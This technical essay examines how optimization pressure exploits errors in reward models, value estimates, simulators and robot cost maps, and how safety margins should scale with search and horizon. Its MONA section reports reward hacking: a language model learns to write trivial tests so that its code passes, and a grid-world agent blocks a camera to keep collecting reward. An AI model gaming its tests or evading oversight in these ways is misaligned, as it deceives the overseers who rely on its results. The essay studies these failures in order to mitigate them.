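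NEUBAY still keeps a safety margin by stopping a practice run when the simulators disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. When runs stopped at a lower level of disagreement, one that only 10% of the data exceed, the average D4RL locomotion score fell from 80.1 to 22.5, because the shorter runs relied more on the inflated estimates.

The results support Bayesian adaptation for some kinds of data. Ni and colleagues count NEUBAY among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and on 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderately broad coverage. It was among the best on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets that covered a narrow range of behaviour. It averaged 28.8 over all six AntMaze tasks, while the best other method that used a simulator averaged 64.9. A narrow dataset gives the simulators little to learn from, and pessimism then usually works better.

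### When the reward itself is wrong

Most of this research differs from the chatbot problem in two ways. First, the agent does most of its optimizing during training, so nobody sets a penalty and then increases the search 64-fold. Second, the errors are mainly in predicting what will happen next or long-term value. The rewards in the data are usually correct, so more data makes the estimates more accurate, and a penalty proportional to 1/√n can safely shrink as the amount of data, n, grows.

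A reward model can have errors that more data does not remove. Suppose human raters overvalue confident answers by half a point. Going from 100 comparisons to 10,000 would cut the penalty in these theorems to a tenth of its size, but the half-point error would remain. The theorems therefore support shrinking the penalty as data accumulate only if the labels are right on average.

Some evidence suggests that pessimism also helps when the reward is wrong. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that offline agents can learn the right behaviour from the wrong rewards, and tests this on simulated walking robots and on tasks where a robot arm handles objects. It attributes this to pessimism combined with a "positive data bias" in the datasets.

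Suppose a hopping robot is upright in most of its data, and each recording ends when it falls. Someone then replaces every reward with zero, so the rewards no longer favour hopping over falling. A pessimistic agent still learns to stay upright, because it gives a low value to whatever lies outside the data, including what happens after a fall.

Here the penalty protects the agent by keeping it close to the recorded behaviour, much as a quantilizer stays close to its trusted policy. This protection depends on the recorded behaviour being good. If the recordings mostly showed the robot lying on the floor, the same penalty would not encourage it to get up.

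## Does planning further ahead call for a larger margin?

A planner tries out sequences of actions in a simulator, then takes the first action of the sequence that scores highest. Developers can make it search harder without retraining by letting it look more steps ahead. Looking further ahead has three effects, only two of which call for more caution.

A longer horizon gives the planner more plans to choose from. In the earlier example with four actions, going from 5 steps to 10 raises the number of plans from 1,024 to about a million, so more of the winning score comes from errors that happen to favor that plan. The planner also depends more on its simulator. A learned simulator predicts each state from its own previous prediction, so its errors compound. But the planner depends less on its *value estimate*, a learned guess at the rewards that will follow the last step of a plan, because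 discounting reduces the estimate's weight with every added step. Whether the margin should grow therefore depends on which is less reliable, the simulator or the value estimate.

### Tree search with a perfect simulator

Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021), in *Improve Agents without Retraining*, added tree search to agents that already played Atari games at a superhuman level. They planned with the game emulator, so the simulator made no errors. The search tried every sequence of actions up to a fixed depth, added up the points each one earned and scored the final position with the agent's value network. At depth 0, the agent plays as before, without search.

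Looking ahead often lowered the agents' scores, sometimes to the level of random play, even though the simulator was perfect. The drop was largest when the agents looked only one step ahead.

In one position in Breakout, a bat-and-ball game, the ball was falling and the agent needed to move left. Without search, the network correctly rated left as the best move. With a one-step search, the network gave the lowest value to the position after moving left, so the agent moved right. The agent had nearly always moved left in training, so the network had learned that the resulting position was dangerous. Positions that follow other moves were rare in training, and the network overrated them.

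The one-step search agreed with the original agent in only 18% of situations in Breakout and 2% in Frostbite. To gauge the network's errors, the researchers compared its value for a move before and after simulating that move for one step. For moves the agent would not have chosen, this difference, the *Bellman error*, was 1.5 times as large in Breakout and twice as large in Frostbite as for moves it would have chosen.

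### A margin that rises and then shrinks

Hallak and colleagues calculate how much these errors favour unfamiliar moves. They assume that the errors at the ends of the plans are independent and normal, with standard deviation σₒ for plans that begin with the agent's preferred action and a larger σₑ for all others. With A actions, a search to depth d compares Aᵈ plans. By the extreme-value formula from earlier, the largest error among the unfamiliar plans is about σₑ√(2d log A). The plans that begin with the preferred action number only Aᵈ⁻¹, so their largest error is about σₒ√(2(d−1) log A). The difference, with a small adjustment, is

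B = √(2 log A)·(σₑ√d − σₒ√(d−1)) − (σₑ − σₒ)/2.

For large d, this grows in proportion to √(d log A). The value estimate is weighted by γᵈ in a plan's total, where γ is the discount factor, so the search subtracts γᵈB from every plan that begins with an unfamiliar action. It subtracts nothing from plans that begin with the preferred action, so the deduction can change which plan scores highest, which a uniform deduction could not do.

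The table shows the deduction for 4 actions, noise of 1 and 2, and a discount factor of 0.99. The last column uses a theorem from the same paper to give an upper bound on how often the corrected search picks the wrong branch when the true gap between the branches is 2.

| Depth | Excess error B | Weight γᵈ | Deduction γᵈB | Wrong branch, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.98 | 2.5 | 42% |
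| 4 | 3.3 | 0.96 | 3.1 | 25% |
| 16 | 6.4 | 0.85 | 5.4 | 6% |
| 50 | 11.4 | 0.61 | 6.9 | 1% |
| 200 | 23.1 | 0.13 | 3.1 | 0.01% |

The margin peaks when plans are about 50 steps long, which is half the effective horizon in this example. At 200 steps it is back to its size at 4 steps, because real points from the emulator make up most of each plan's total. But no computer could search every plan at these depths. There are already 4 billion plans of 16 steps, so an exhaustive search in this example would always stop while the margin was still rising. With a discount factor of 0.9, the margin would peak at 4 or 5 steps, and a designer might see it shrink in practice.

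Hallak and colleagues cite their theorem to explain why a one-step search did the most damage. In their model, the highest score in a deeper tree varies less, so it is a better guide to the best branch. This explanation is incomplete, because the theorem covers the corrected search and the damage occurred without the correction. Their exact formula also gives a deduction of only 1.7 at depth 1, less than at any depth in the table. Another likely reason is that a one-step search counts almost none of the points a move will earn, so its scores come almost entirely from the value network.

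### How well the correction worked

The corrected search improved on the original agents at depth 1 and kept improving up to depth 4, the deepest tested. At depth 4, it more than doubled the original score in several games and raised it about fivefold in BeamRider. In Asteroids, plain search did as well as corrected search. Plain search did the most harm in Frostbite. This fits the formula, because Frostbite has 18 actions and therefore the most plans to compare.

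The search estimates σₒ and σₑ from the Bellman errors in each situation, so it deducts more where the network's values are less consistent. But Hallak and colleagues also multiplied the deduction by a constant and tried several values for it. The theory therefore determined how the margin changed with depth, while the games' true scores helped determine its overall size. A system that never observes its true reward could not tune the constant this way. Some tuning is probably necessary because the assumption of independent errors is too pessimistic. Neighbouring positions look alike, so the network is likely to make similar errors on them.

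The researchers also trained new agents that used tree search from the start. These needed no correction, because the network learned from the positions that the search reached. After two days of training, an agent that searched to a depth of 4 scored 17,929 in Asteroids, while one that searched to a depth of 1 scored 2,093. Deeper search was not always better, since a depth of 3 scored highest in Video Pinball. Training with search corrects the value estimate itself, but it has to happen before deployment and at roughly the depth the system will use.

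### Charging for uncertainty at every step

The deduction in tree search covers only the value estimate at the end of a plan. When the simulator is also learned, a planner can make a deduction for uncertainty at each step. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) starts with five plans from a trained policy and adjusts their actions to raise the predicted reward. It subtracts 0.01 times the uncertainty at each step from a plan's score, and measures uncertainty by how much several value networks disagree. The weight is the same on all 24 of its simulated robot tasks.

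With this design, the total penalty grows with the horizon even though the weight is fixed. A three-step plan has four penalty terms, one for each step and one for the final state, and a 30-step plan would have 31. If the uncertainty is the same at every step, the penalty grows almost eightfold. That is appropriate if the errors all have the same sign, because they add up in full. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and their combined size grows only 2.8-fold.

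Spieler and Behnke also discount the rewards at distant steps but not the penalties, so their total penalty never shrinks as the horizon grows, unlike the deduction that Hallak and colleagues use. Both choices make sense in their own setting. Hallak and colleagues use a perfect simulator, which makes distant steps more trustworthy than the value estimate, while Spieler and Behnke use a learned one, which may not. Spieler and Behnke planned only three steps ahead, so their results do not test the penalty at long horizons.

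### Shortening the horizon instead

A designer who distrusts the simulator can also have the agent plan less far ahead. Jiang and colleagues analysed this choice in 2015 for an agent that estimates how its environment works from m samples of every action in every state. The agent then finds the best policy in its estimated model, using a smaller discount factor than the one that defines the task. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) restates the resulting bound.

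Let H be the effective horizon of the task, h the one the agent plans with, and ε the possible error in the estimated model. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound on the agent's loss simplifies to

(H − h) + 2h(h − 1)ε.

The first term is the cost of short-sightedness, and the second is the cost of model error, which grows roughly with the square of the horizon. If ε does not depend on h, the sum is smallest at

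h = ½ + 1/(4ε).

Suppose the task has an effective horizon of 100 steps and ε is 0.01. The best planning horizon is then about 25 steps, where the bound is 87 out of a possible 100. The bound at the full horizon is 198, which guarantees nothing. ε shrinks with the square root of m, so four times as much data halves it. This doubles the best horizon to about 50 steps and lowers the bound to 75.

More computing power doesn't change this answer, since the agent already finds the best policy its model allows. Search does enter the formula through ε, which includes the logarithm of the number of policies that could be optimal at the chosen horizon. Ignoring ties, there is just one such policy if the agent cares only about the next reward, but there may be a great many if it looks far ahead. A longer horizon therefore gives the agent more ways to be misled by its model, much as a larger n does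 in best-of-n.

The bound is far too loose to use for setting a horizon. Even in an environment with 10 states and 2 actions, bringing ε down to 0.01 with 95% confidence could take about 68,000 samples of every action in every state. Khetarpal and colleagues simulated an environment of that size with only 5 to 50 samples and found the same pattern, in which more data lowered the loss and made a longer horizon best. The analysis also assumes that the agent has no estimate of value beyond its horizon. A planner with a good estimate would lose less by looking only a few steps ahead.

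Khetarpal and colleagues extend the idea to an agent that faces a series of related tasks, such as a robot that works in one similar building after another. It averages what it learned in earlier tasks and combines this average with the data from the current one. After many tasks, the weight on the average is close to

1/(σ²m + 1),

where σ measures how much the tasks differ. With σ = 0.1, the average gets 91% of the weight when there are 10 samples of each action and 9% when there are 1,000. As tasks accumulate, the average becomes more accurate and the agent can plan further ahead, so the paper proposes rules for slowly raising the discount factor. Past tasks can help only so much, though, because their bound includes a term for the differences between tasks that remains however many the agent has seen.

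As in Aouad and colleagues' advice for best-of-n, more data justifies more search.

### What happens with learned simulators

*HaM-World* (2026) directly tests the effect of changing the horizon at deployment. Its planner controls simulated robots using a learned simulator (a *world model*). It samples 128 sequences of actions, keeps the 16 with the highest predicted returns, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats this six times. The researchers trained the system with a horizon of 6 steps, then changed only the horizon, without retraining the networks. The prediction errors in the table are squared errors in the model's internal description of the state.

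| Task | Return at 6 steps | Best return (horizon) | Return at 20 steps | Error after 7 steps | Error after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | 58.9 | 63.6 (12) | 61.7 | 1.97 | 7.30 |
| Running cheetah | 184.4 | 196.2 (14) | 168.1 | 2.74 | 9.45 |
| Spinning an object | 254.0 | 254.0 (6) | 36.0 | 2.53 | 11.55 |
| Reaching a target | 150.6 | 150.6 (6) | 126.0 | 3.68 | 14.05 |

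The best planning horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. On three of the four tasks, planning 20 steps ahead gave a lower return than planning 6 steps ahead, although it took more than three times as long. The exception was swinging up a pole, which also had the smallest prediction error at 20 steps.

The figures do not separate the effect of compounding error, the obvious explanation, from other causes. When the sequences became more than three times as long, the planner still sampled 128 at a time, so it covered a much smaller share of the possible plans. The size of the error also doesn't predict the size of the loss. Reaching had the largest error at 20 steps and lost 16% of its return, while spinning had a smaller error and lost 86%.

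One reason for this mismatch is that errors do harm only when they change how the plans rank. *HaM-World* tested this by having its model and an older one, TD-MPC2, rank the same 64 plans from the same starting points in 600 scenarios. The newer model, which had smaller prediction errors at short horizons, put the truly best plan first 33% of the time, compared with 15% for TD-MPC2. By 20 steps, however, TD-MPC2 had the smaller error on all four tasks, so a horizon that suits one model may not suit another.

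### A more accurate model that plans worse

Accurate one-step predictions do not guarantee good plans over many steps. Singh (2026) found this in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* while reproducing LeWorldModel, a system that learns to predict what will happen in a simple world of two rooms joined by a door. Its planner looks for actions that bring the predicted state close to a goal. Singh compared three trained models on the same 50 episodes. The one-step error is measured relative to a prediction that nothing moves, and lower is better. The other columns show the share of goals reached.

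| Model | One-step error | Goal 25 frames away | Goal 100 frames away, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 frames away, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's earlier model | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Original LeWorldModel | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected model | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |

The more accurate models did better on nearby goals, but the least accurate model was by far the best on distant ones. With 50 steps, the two more accurate models finished further from the goal on average than an agent that moved at random, and many of their failures were large overshoots. More time helped them little.

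Singh varied the distance to the goal but kept the planning horizon at five blocks of five actions. The planner could not simulate far enough ahead to reach distant goals, so it had to score each plan by how close the plan's final state seemed to the goal. That score plays the same role as a value estimate. If the measure of closeness is misleading, an accurate simulator could make the results worse by helping the planner pursue it more effectively. Singh similarly suggests that a sharper model leads the planner to commit to extreme movements, but did not test this.

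The comparison has other weaknesses. The two models that overshot predict from three past frames and the other predicts from one, so the difference could come from memory rather than accuracy. Singh also trained each model only once. But even this single case shows that one-step error can be a bad basis for a margin. A designer who set the margin in proportion to that error would have given the smallest margins to the two models that failed.

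### Varying both the margin and the horizon

Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, varied the safety margin and the planning horizon separately. In his two tasks, a simulated robot drives to a series of goals while avoiding hazards, and an episode ends as soon as the robot touches a hazard. The robot plans with a model learned from recorded data, and part of that model is a network that estimates the distance to the nearest hazard. The margin is an extra distance, from zero to half a metre, that the planner tries to keep from hazards.

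*Successive convexification* improves a plan in small steps. The planner replaces the learned model with a linear approximation that is accurate near the current plan, solves this easier problem exactly, and repeats this around the new plan. Younger started it from the result of a small random search and compared it with two planners that use only random search. Those two sampled 128 times as many sequences in the same amount of time.

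On the easier task, with a horizon of 10 steps, a larger margin reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 57% with no margin to 7% with 0.5 metres. But the average return peaked at 1.9 with a margin of 0.1 metres and fell to 0.6 with 0.5 metres. On the harder task, which has more obstacles, collisions fell from 37% to 13% at margins of 0.1 and 0.2 metres, then rose to 43% at 0.5 metres.

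A margin of half a metre left the robot few acceptable routes through the obstacles on the harder task. On 26% of steps, the planner settled on a plan that broke the margin and had no acceptable plan nearby, compared with almost no steps without a margin. The two random-search planners showed the same pattern. A larger margin can therefore make a system less safe if it leaves no acceptable option and the system has no fallback.

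Younger then fixed the margin at 0.2 metres and compared horizons of 10, 20 and 30 steps on the easier task. All the planners became safer at the longer horizons, so a longer horizon did not require a larger margin here. However, each horizon had its own learned model, trained on correspondingly longer stretches of data, which may explain some or all of the improvement. He also did not test other margins at 20 or 30 steps, where a smaller one might have been enough.

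The results also give some evidence about search strength, since successive convexification, which optimized more effectively than the two random-search planners, was not harmed more by the learned model's overestimates. At 10 steps, it collided in 21% of episodes in the main comparison, and each random-search planner in 25%, a difference that could be due to chance. At 20 and 30 steps, it earned clearly higher returns than either. The model overestimated the returns of all three planners, but no more for successive convexification than for the others.

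The estimated distance to hazards was a good warning signal. With margins of at least 0.1 metres, a collision soon followed 0.04% of the plans that met the safety constraint and 3% of those that did not. For each planner, at least 93% of collisions came after a plan that failed the constraint. The robot kept driving after these failures because Younger had given it no fallback. He suggests using the signal to hand control to a backup system, which would probably prevent more collisions than a larger margin. The tests covered only two tasks, with 30 episodes for each setting.

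### Limiting the horizon of training

If the reward is wrong, a longer horizon can also cause harm even when the simulator and the value estimate are both accurate. An agent that optimizes over many steps can learn to take an early action whose only benefit is to make a later exploit possible. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) address this in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval").

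Suppose a language model first writes tests for a programming task and then writes code, and the reward depends on whether the code passes those tests. The code passes thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial ones 100% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes the final reward back to the earlier step, so the model learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, each step earns only its own immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, regardless of later results. If the overseer gives thorough tests 0.9 and trivial ones 0.2, the model learns to write thorough tests.

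The model can still take steps that help in the long term, because the overseer can approve a step for its expected later benefits. Approval therefore replaces the value estimate. An ordinary value estimate is learned from the rewards that actually follow, including any that come from exploits, whereas approval reflects only what the overseer can foresee and endorse.

Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of the programming example. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were too easy, but training with MONA did not. In a simple grid world, an agent trained the ordinary way learned to block a camera with a box so it could keep collecting rewards, while an agent trained with MONA did not.

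MONA limits how far ahead training optimizes, so it needs no estimate of how wrong the reward is. But the agent cannot learn a good long-term strategy whose value the overseer fails to see. MONA also does not stop single-step exploits, such as an answer that immediately fools the overseer, and it protects only training. If a developer later sampled 1,024 pairs of tests and code from the trained model and picked the pair with the best final reward, that search could again favour trivial tests.

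## How do robot planners cope with errors in their cost maps?

A robot that drives across open country often plans on a *cost map*, a grid in which each cell holds an estimate of how slow or dangerous the ground is to cross. The estimates come from camera and laser scanner data, usually processed by a trained network. A shortest-path planner adds up the costs along possible routes and picks the route with the lowest total. If a patch of mud looks like firm grass, its estimated cost is too low, and every route through it looks better than it is. The chosen route therefore tends to contain a higher proportion of underestimated cells than the map as a whole, just as best-of-n tends to select an answer that the reward model scores too high.

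### Why the underestimate grows with the length of the route

Suppose every cell has the same true cost, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The robot crosses L cells and can go one of two ways at each, so it has up to 2ᴸ routes. Errors along a route partly cancel, so the error in a route's total cost has a standard deviation of σ√L. By the union bound from earlier, the largest of n such errors averages at most √(2 log n) standard deviations. With n = 2ᴸ, the best-looking route's cost is too low by at most

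σ√L·√(2L log 2) ≈ 1.18σL.

| Cells crossed | Typical error on a route chosen in advance | Bound for the best-looking route |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2σ | 11.8σ |
| 100 | 10σ | 118σ |
| 1,000 | 32σ | 1,177σ |

Because routes share cells, the underestimate is smaller than the bound, but it still grows in proportion to L. Even a planner that looked only one cell ahead, and always moved to whichever of the two next cells had the lower estimated cost, would underestimate the cost by an average of 0.56σ per cell. A full search finds a route whose estimated cost is at least as low.

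A team that checked its map by driving routes picked in advance would see errors of about 10σ on a 100-cell route. A margin of that size would be far too small for the route the planner picks.

The margin for a whole route therefore has to grow with the route's length, but adding a fixed 1.18σ to the cost of every cell covers routes of any length. Like the uniform deductions discussed earlier, this addition cannot change the choice between two routes of equal length. It only makes longer routes less attractive relative to shorter ones or to staying put.

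### More routes without more information

Errors in real cost maps are rarely independent. If a camera makes all the ground look firmer than it is by the same amount, this shared error does not change which of two equally long routes the planner chooses.

More often, neighbouring cells share an error because they belong to the same patch of mud or grass. Suppose a route crosses ten patches, the planner chooses between two patches each time, and the error for crossing a patch has a standard deviation of 1. The bound on the underestimate is 11.8. If the map is redrawn with cells a tenth as wide, each route crosses 100 cells and there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ routes. A designer who counted routes would raise the margin to 37. But the new routes pass through the same patches, with the same ten errors, so the planner has almost no new errors to exploit.

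Freedom of movement is different because it can give the planner access to new errors. If the robot can go three ways at each step instead of two, and the cells' errors are independent, the bound rises from 1.18σ to 1.48σ per cell. The map contains no more information, but the planner has more ways to string underestimated cells together.

As with best-of-n, none of this matters if each cell's cost is a correct posterior mean, because the expected cost of a route is then the sum of its cells' costs, however many routes the planner compares.

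### When the designer forgot the lava

A cost map can also be wrong because its designer overlooked something. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer who expects her robot to meet only grass and dirt. She rewards it for reaching a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which her reward function does not cover.

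Their robot treats the reward function as evidence about what the designer wants. It asks which true rewards would have made her function a good choice for the terrain she had in mind. The reward of a route is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of grass cells, and the robot's posterior for the true weights w is proportional to

P(w)·exp(β·w·φ)/Z(w).

P(w) is the prior. φ gives the average features of the behaviour that her function produces on the training map, and β is her assumed skill at designing rewards. Z(w) adjusts for how well the behaviour from other reward functions would have done. The training map has no lava, so the lava weight doesn't affect behaviour there, and its posterior is the same as its prior. The posterior therefore allows for lava being either harmless or disastrous.

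The robot samples plausible reward functions from the posterior and plans for the worst of them. Planning for their average would ignore the uncertainty, since the average is itself a single reward function. In tests on small grids called Lavaland, where 5% of the test map was lava, this robot crossed lava less often than one that planned with the designer's reward function as written, even when it had no lava sensor and had to work from 50 raw measurements per cell. It did worse when the designer's reward depended on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

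The robot can look for the worst case once for the whole route or separately at every step. Suppose one sampled reward function gives ash −10 and ice 0, while another does the reverse. A route that crosses one cell of each scores −10 if a single function applies to the whole route, but −20 if the robot assumes the worst at each step. Neither function gives the route −20, yet Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that planning for the worst at every step was substantially more robust.

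They suspect that sampling is the reason. Suppose there are three unfamiliar terrains, and each sampled function has an independent 10% chance of rating each one as dangerous. With 50 samples, there is a 98% chance that every terrain looks dangerous in at least one sample, which is all that step-by-step planning needs. The chance that at least one of the 50 samples rates all three as dangerous is only 5%.

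This margin grows with the number of unfamiliar cells on a route. It also grows with the number of sampled reward functions, because a larger sample includes more extreme ones. It does not depend on how many routes the planner compares.

Worst-case planning also depends on where the zero point of the score is set. If the designer shifts the features so that one action always scores zero, the robot takes that action unless another scores higher under every sampled function. Setting the average features of the training map to zero gave the best results, and it makes the robot favour routes like those it already knows. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important.

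### Planning for poor traction

Off-road robots face two kinds of uncertainty. Two bushes can look the same but only one stops the robot, and more data would not remove this uncertainty. The robot can also meet terrain unlike anything in its training data. *EVORA* (Cai, Ancha and colleagues, 2023) handles the two separately.

The network predicts *traction*, the ratio of a robot's actual speed to its commanded speed. It uses *evidential* learning, so it outputs both a distribution over possible traction values and an amount of evidence for that distribution. The evidence is high for terrain that resembles the training data. The final prediction is a weighted average of the network's distribution and a flat prior. If there are 20 possible traction values, the prior counts as 20 observations. The network's distribution then gets 90% of the weight on familiar terrain with evidence worth 180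 observations, but only 20% on strange terrain with evidence worth 5.

For the first kind of uncertainty, the planner uses the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average over the worst share α of outcomes. Suppose traction in a bush is 0.1 in 30% of cases and 0.9 in the rest. The average over all cases is 0.66, but the average over the worst half is 0.42. The planner simulates each route as if traction took this lower value at every step. An alternative method simulates each route on many sampled traction maps and averages the worst share α of total travel times. As in Lavaland, the step-by-step method did as well or better when the planner was cautious enough, and it needed much less computing.

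On simulated ground that was 70% vegetation, making the planner more cautious by lowering α raised the success rate at first, but then the rate levelled off and fell. This planner always looks ten seconds ahead. The worse the traction it assumes, the less ground its simulated robot covers in that time, so a very cautious planner cannot search far enough to find a way around large obstacles.

The best settings on real robots were only mildly cautious. A small racing car was fastest without failures at α = 0.8, and a legged robot did best at α = 0.9. At α = 1, where the planner uses average traction, the car turned too late for a shortcut through the vegetation. These tests had only five or six runs per setting.

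To handle unfamiliar terrain, the planner gives each cell a confidence score based on how common its features were in the training data, and it avoids cells that score below a threshold. In a simulation that used data from one forest for training and another for testing, raising the threshold increased the success rate by up to 30%, and nearly every run succeeded at a threshold of 0.75. *Probabilistic Traversability Model for Risk-Aware Motion Planning in Off-Road Environments* (Cai, Everett and colleagues, 2022) had already reported a gain of the same size with a simpler score. Both tests used two routes that the researchers had chosen for their difficulty, so the benefit is probably smaller on ordinary routes.

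The higher threshold also made the robot take longer to reach its goal, because it had to go around more cells. This delay was shorter when the planner gave unfamiliar cells a large penalty instead of assuming they had no traction. But outdoors, the legged robot saved time by avoiding unfamiliar terrain, because otherwise it got stuck in tall vegetation and people had to free it.

A risk threshold also worked in a demanding competition. In *ArtPlanner*, Wellhausen and Hutter (2023) explain that a simple shortest-path cost can lead legged robots to step close to obstacles and edges. Their planner uses a network to predict the time, energy and risk of each short movement, and discards movements with predicted risk above a threshold. Because this planner would check every route, a separate exploration planner could propose routes with no safety margin. Four robots used the system for 90 minutes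 in the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics contest, without a planning or walking failure, though this was not a controlled test of the threshold.

### Raising the cost of ground the robot cannot see

A bump can hide a crater behind it. The robot has to guess the shape of the hidden ground, and guessing a smooth surface makes a route across it look easy. In *Occlusion-Aware, Quasi-Static, Stability-Oriented Trajectory Planning on Uneven Terrain*, Manoharan, Mundane and colleagues (2026) calculate how errors in the guess would change the robot's tilt and the slope under each wheel, and raise the route's cost accordingly. Hidden ground raises a route's cost only if it affects the robot on that route.

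The cost of tilting is proportional to the square of the angle, and the average square of an uncertain quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance. If the predicted tilt is 5° with a standard deviation of 10°, the expected cost is 25 + 100 = 125, compared with 25 for a certain tilt of 5°. The experiments used weights that make the penalty add exactly this variance, so the planner was minimizing an approximate expected cost, with no extra margin for caution.

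In 180 simulated trips over six terrains, the robot failed on 18.9% with the penalty and 34.4% without it. It succeeded only with the penalty on 38 trips and only without it on 10. A different planner, which bars the robot from any cell whose height is too uncertain, failed on 41.7%, but it also differed in other ways. Manoharan and colleagues warn that such bans can be too cautious when all the visible ground is steep, since the hidden ground may be the better choice.

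### A margin that covers every route

*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets a margin that does not depend on the route the planner picks. The robot has to keep 4 metres from people, 2 from trucks, 1 from cars and half a metre from trees. It builds a map that gives the probability of each label in each cell, but the probabilities are unreliable, especially when trees partly hide a person.

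*Conformal prediction* uses past errors to correct for this, without assuming anything about how the errors are distributed. The researchers took 50 environments with known labels. For each, they recorded the map's worst error, which is one minus the lowest probability it gave to a correct label. They then calculated a limit that the worst error in a new environment should stay below with, say, 90% probability. If the limit is 0.95, the planner has to consider every label with a probability of at least 5%. The robot must then stay 4 metres away from a cell that is 94% likely to be a tree and 6% likely to be a person. If no route meets all these distance requirements, the robot explores until it has a clearer view.

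In theory, the worst error is taken over every cell on every possible path, so the guarantee holds for whichever path the planner chooses. A planner that compared more routes would therefore not need a larger margin.

The table shows results from about 60 test environments. One comparison planner treated the map's probabilities as accurate, and another used only the most likely label in each cell.

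| Planner | Requested success rate | Actual success rate | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | 95% | 98.4% | 74.7 m |
| Conformal prediction | 90% | 96.7% | 71.7 m |
| Conformal prediction | 85% | 95.1% | 69.7 m |
| Map's own probabilities | 95% | 93.3% | 69.7 m |
| Map's own probabilities | 90% | 76.7% | 66.1 m |
| Map's own probabilities | 85% | 75.0% | 62.5 m |
| Most likely label | – | 65.6% | 48.9 m |

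The most cautious planner's paths were 53% longer than those of the planner that ignored uncertainty. Some of the extra length came from exploration, which made up 19% of the path at the strictest setting.

Sundarsingh and colleagues could not check every possible path, so they used ten random ones per environment. When they varied this number from 1 to 20, the planner's label sets were always correct in 88% to 90% of environments. The strict guarantee still requires checking every path, and a planner that searched for mistakes might find some that 20 random paths had missed. The guarantee also requires new environments to resemble the old ones. After the researchers rearranged the trees and changed the lighting, the share of environments with always-correct label sets fell from 90% to 80%, and the success rate fell from 96.7% to 93.4%.

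### Training the map with the planner

A developer can also correct the costs themselves by training the map together with the planner. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Nathan Ratliff, Andrew Bagnell and Martin Zinkevich, 2006) proposed a method that learns from maps on which an expert has marked a good route. It looks for costs that give the expert's route a lower total cost than every other route by a margin, and the required margin is larger for routes that differ more from the expert's.

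Suppose the margin is one unit for each cell off the expert's route, and the expert's route costs 20. A route with 3 cells off the expert's route then has to cost at least 23, and one with 10 has to cost at least 30. To find violations, the training procedure temporarily lowers the cost of every cell off the expert's route by one unit and runs the planner. If the planner returns a different route, the procedure raises the cost of the terrain types on that route and lowers the cost of those on the expert's route.

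A margin proportional to the number of differing cells fits the earlier calculation, in which the possible underestimate also grew in proportion to path length. But this margin applies only during training, and the robot later plans with the learned costs alone. Like Hallak and colleagues' agents that trained with tree search, the map is trained on the mistakes the planner finds. Training cannot correct the map's costs for terrain that never appears in the training maps, so a robot trained this way could still drive into lava.

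### Learning from failed moves

*Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (Vemula, Oza and colleagues, 2020) presents CMAX, a method that raises the cost of a move only after it turns out differently than the robot's model predicted, rather than adding a margin in advance. The new cost is the number of states in the problem, which is more than any sensible route could cost. The robot then plans again with the rest of the model unchanged.

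In one test, a robot arm tried to lift a dumbbell over a box, using a model in which the dumbbell was light. The arm could not lift it high enough, so the planner, CMAX, penalized the upward moves and found a path behind the box. In a simulated pushing task with obstacles missing from the model, CMAX succeeded in 80% of 20 trials. Methods that tried to learn a correction to the model succeeded in 15% and 50% of trials, and a planner with the correct model succeeded in 85%.

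CMAX is guaranteed to reach its goal within N² steps, where N is the number of states, under certain assumptions, mainly that some route to the goal always avoids the moves already known to be wrong. If the planner can examine N states before each step, the limit falls to N(k+1), where k is the number of wrong moves in the model. On a grid of 10,000 cells with 50 wrong moves, the extra search cuts the limit from 100 million steps to 510,000. Actual runs are much shorter. The guarantee improves with more search without any change in the penalty.

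The approach works only if the robot can notice its mistakes and survive them, so it is unsuitable for hazards like lava. It also works poorly if the model is wrong almost everywhere. On a grid where 80% of the cells were icy and the model knew of no ice, CMAX took an average of 2,869 steps, while an agent that learned without a model took 996. It is also hard to decide how far to generalize from one failure. In large problems, Vemula and colleagues penalize similar moves within a fixed distance of the failed one. If that distance is too large, the robot avoids moves that would have worked, and if it is too small, the robot repeats nearly the same mistake many times.

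### What happens when only the planner gets stronger

None of these experiments varies the planner's strength while keeping the map fixed. For example, Manoharan and colleagues always compared 100 candidate routes in each of five rounds. A direct test would compare the failure rates with 100 and 10,000 candidates per round, using the same map and penalty.

The question of whether caution should grow with search hardly arises for some planners. Sundarsingh and colleagues used A*, a standard algorithm that already finds the lowest-cost route on a grid, so a faster computer would not change its choice. Its search becomes stronger only if the routes get longer, the grid gets finer or the robot gains new ways to move. Younger's comparison of planners, from the previous section, comes closest to testing this question, but his planners differed in search method as well as in how strongly they optimized.

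## How could a deployed system set its margin, and what defeats it?

Before a team raises n from 16 to 256, it can measure how much its reward model overrates the answers that the larger search would return. A random sample of answers can easily miss rare flaws, such as the trick answers in the earlier example, which made up one in 1,000. If the team instead labelled 400 winners of best-of-256, about 90 would be tricks.

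### Calibrating at deployment strength

Suppose the learned reward is a predicted chance, from 0 to 1, that raters will accept an answer. The team could proceed as follows.

1. Take 400 prompts from real use, draw 256 answers to each, and score them as the deployed system would.
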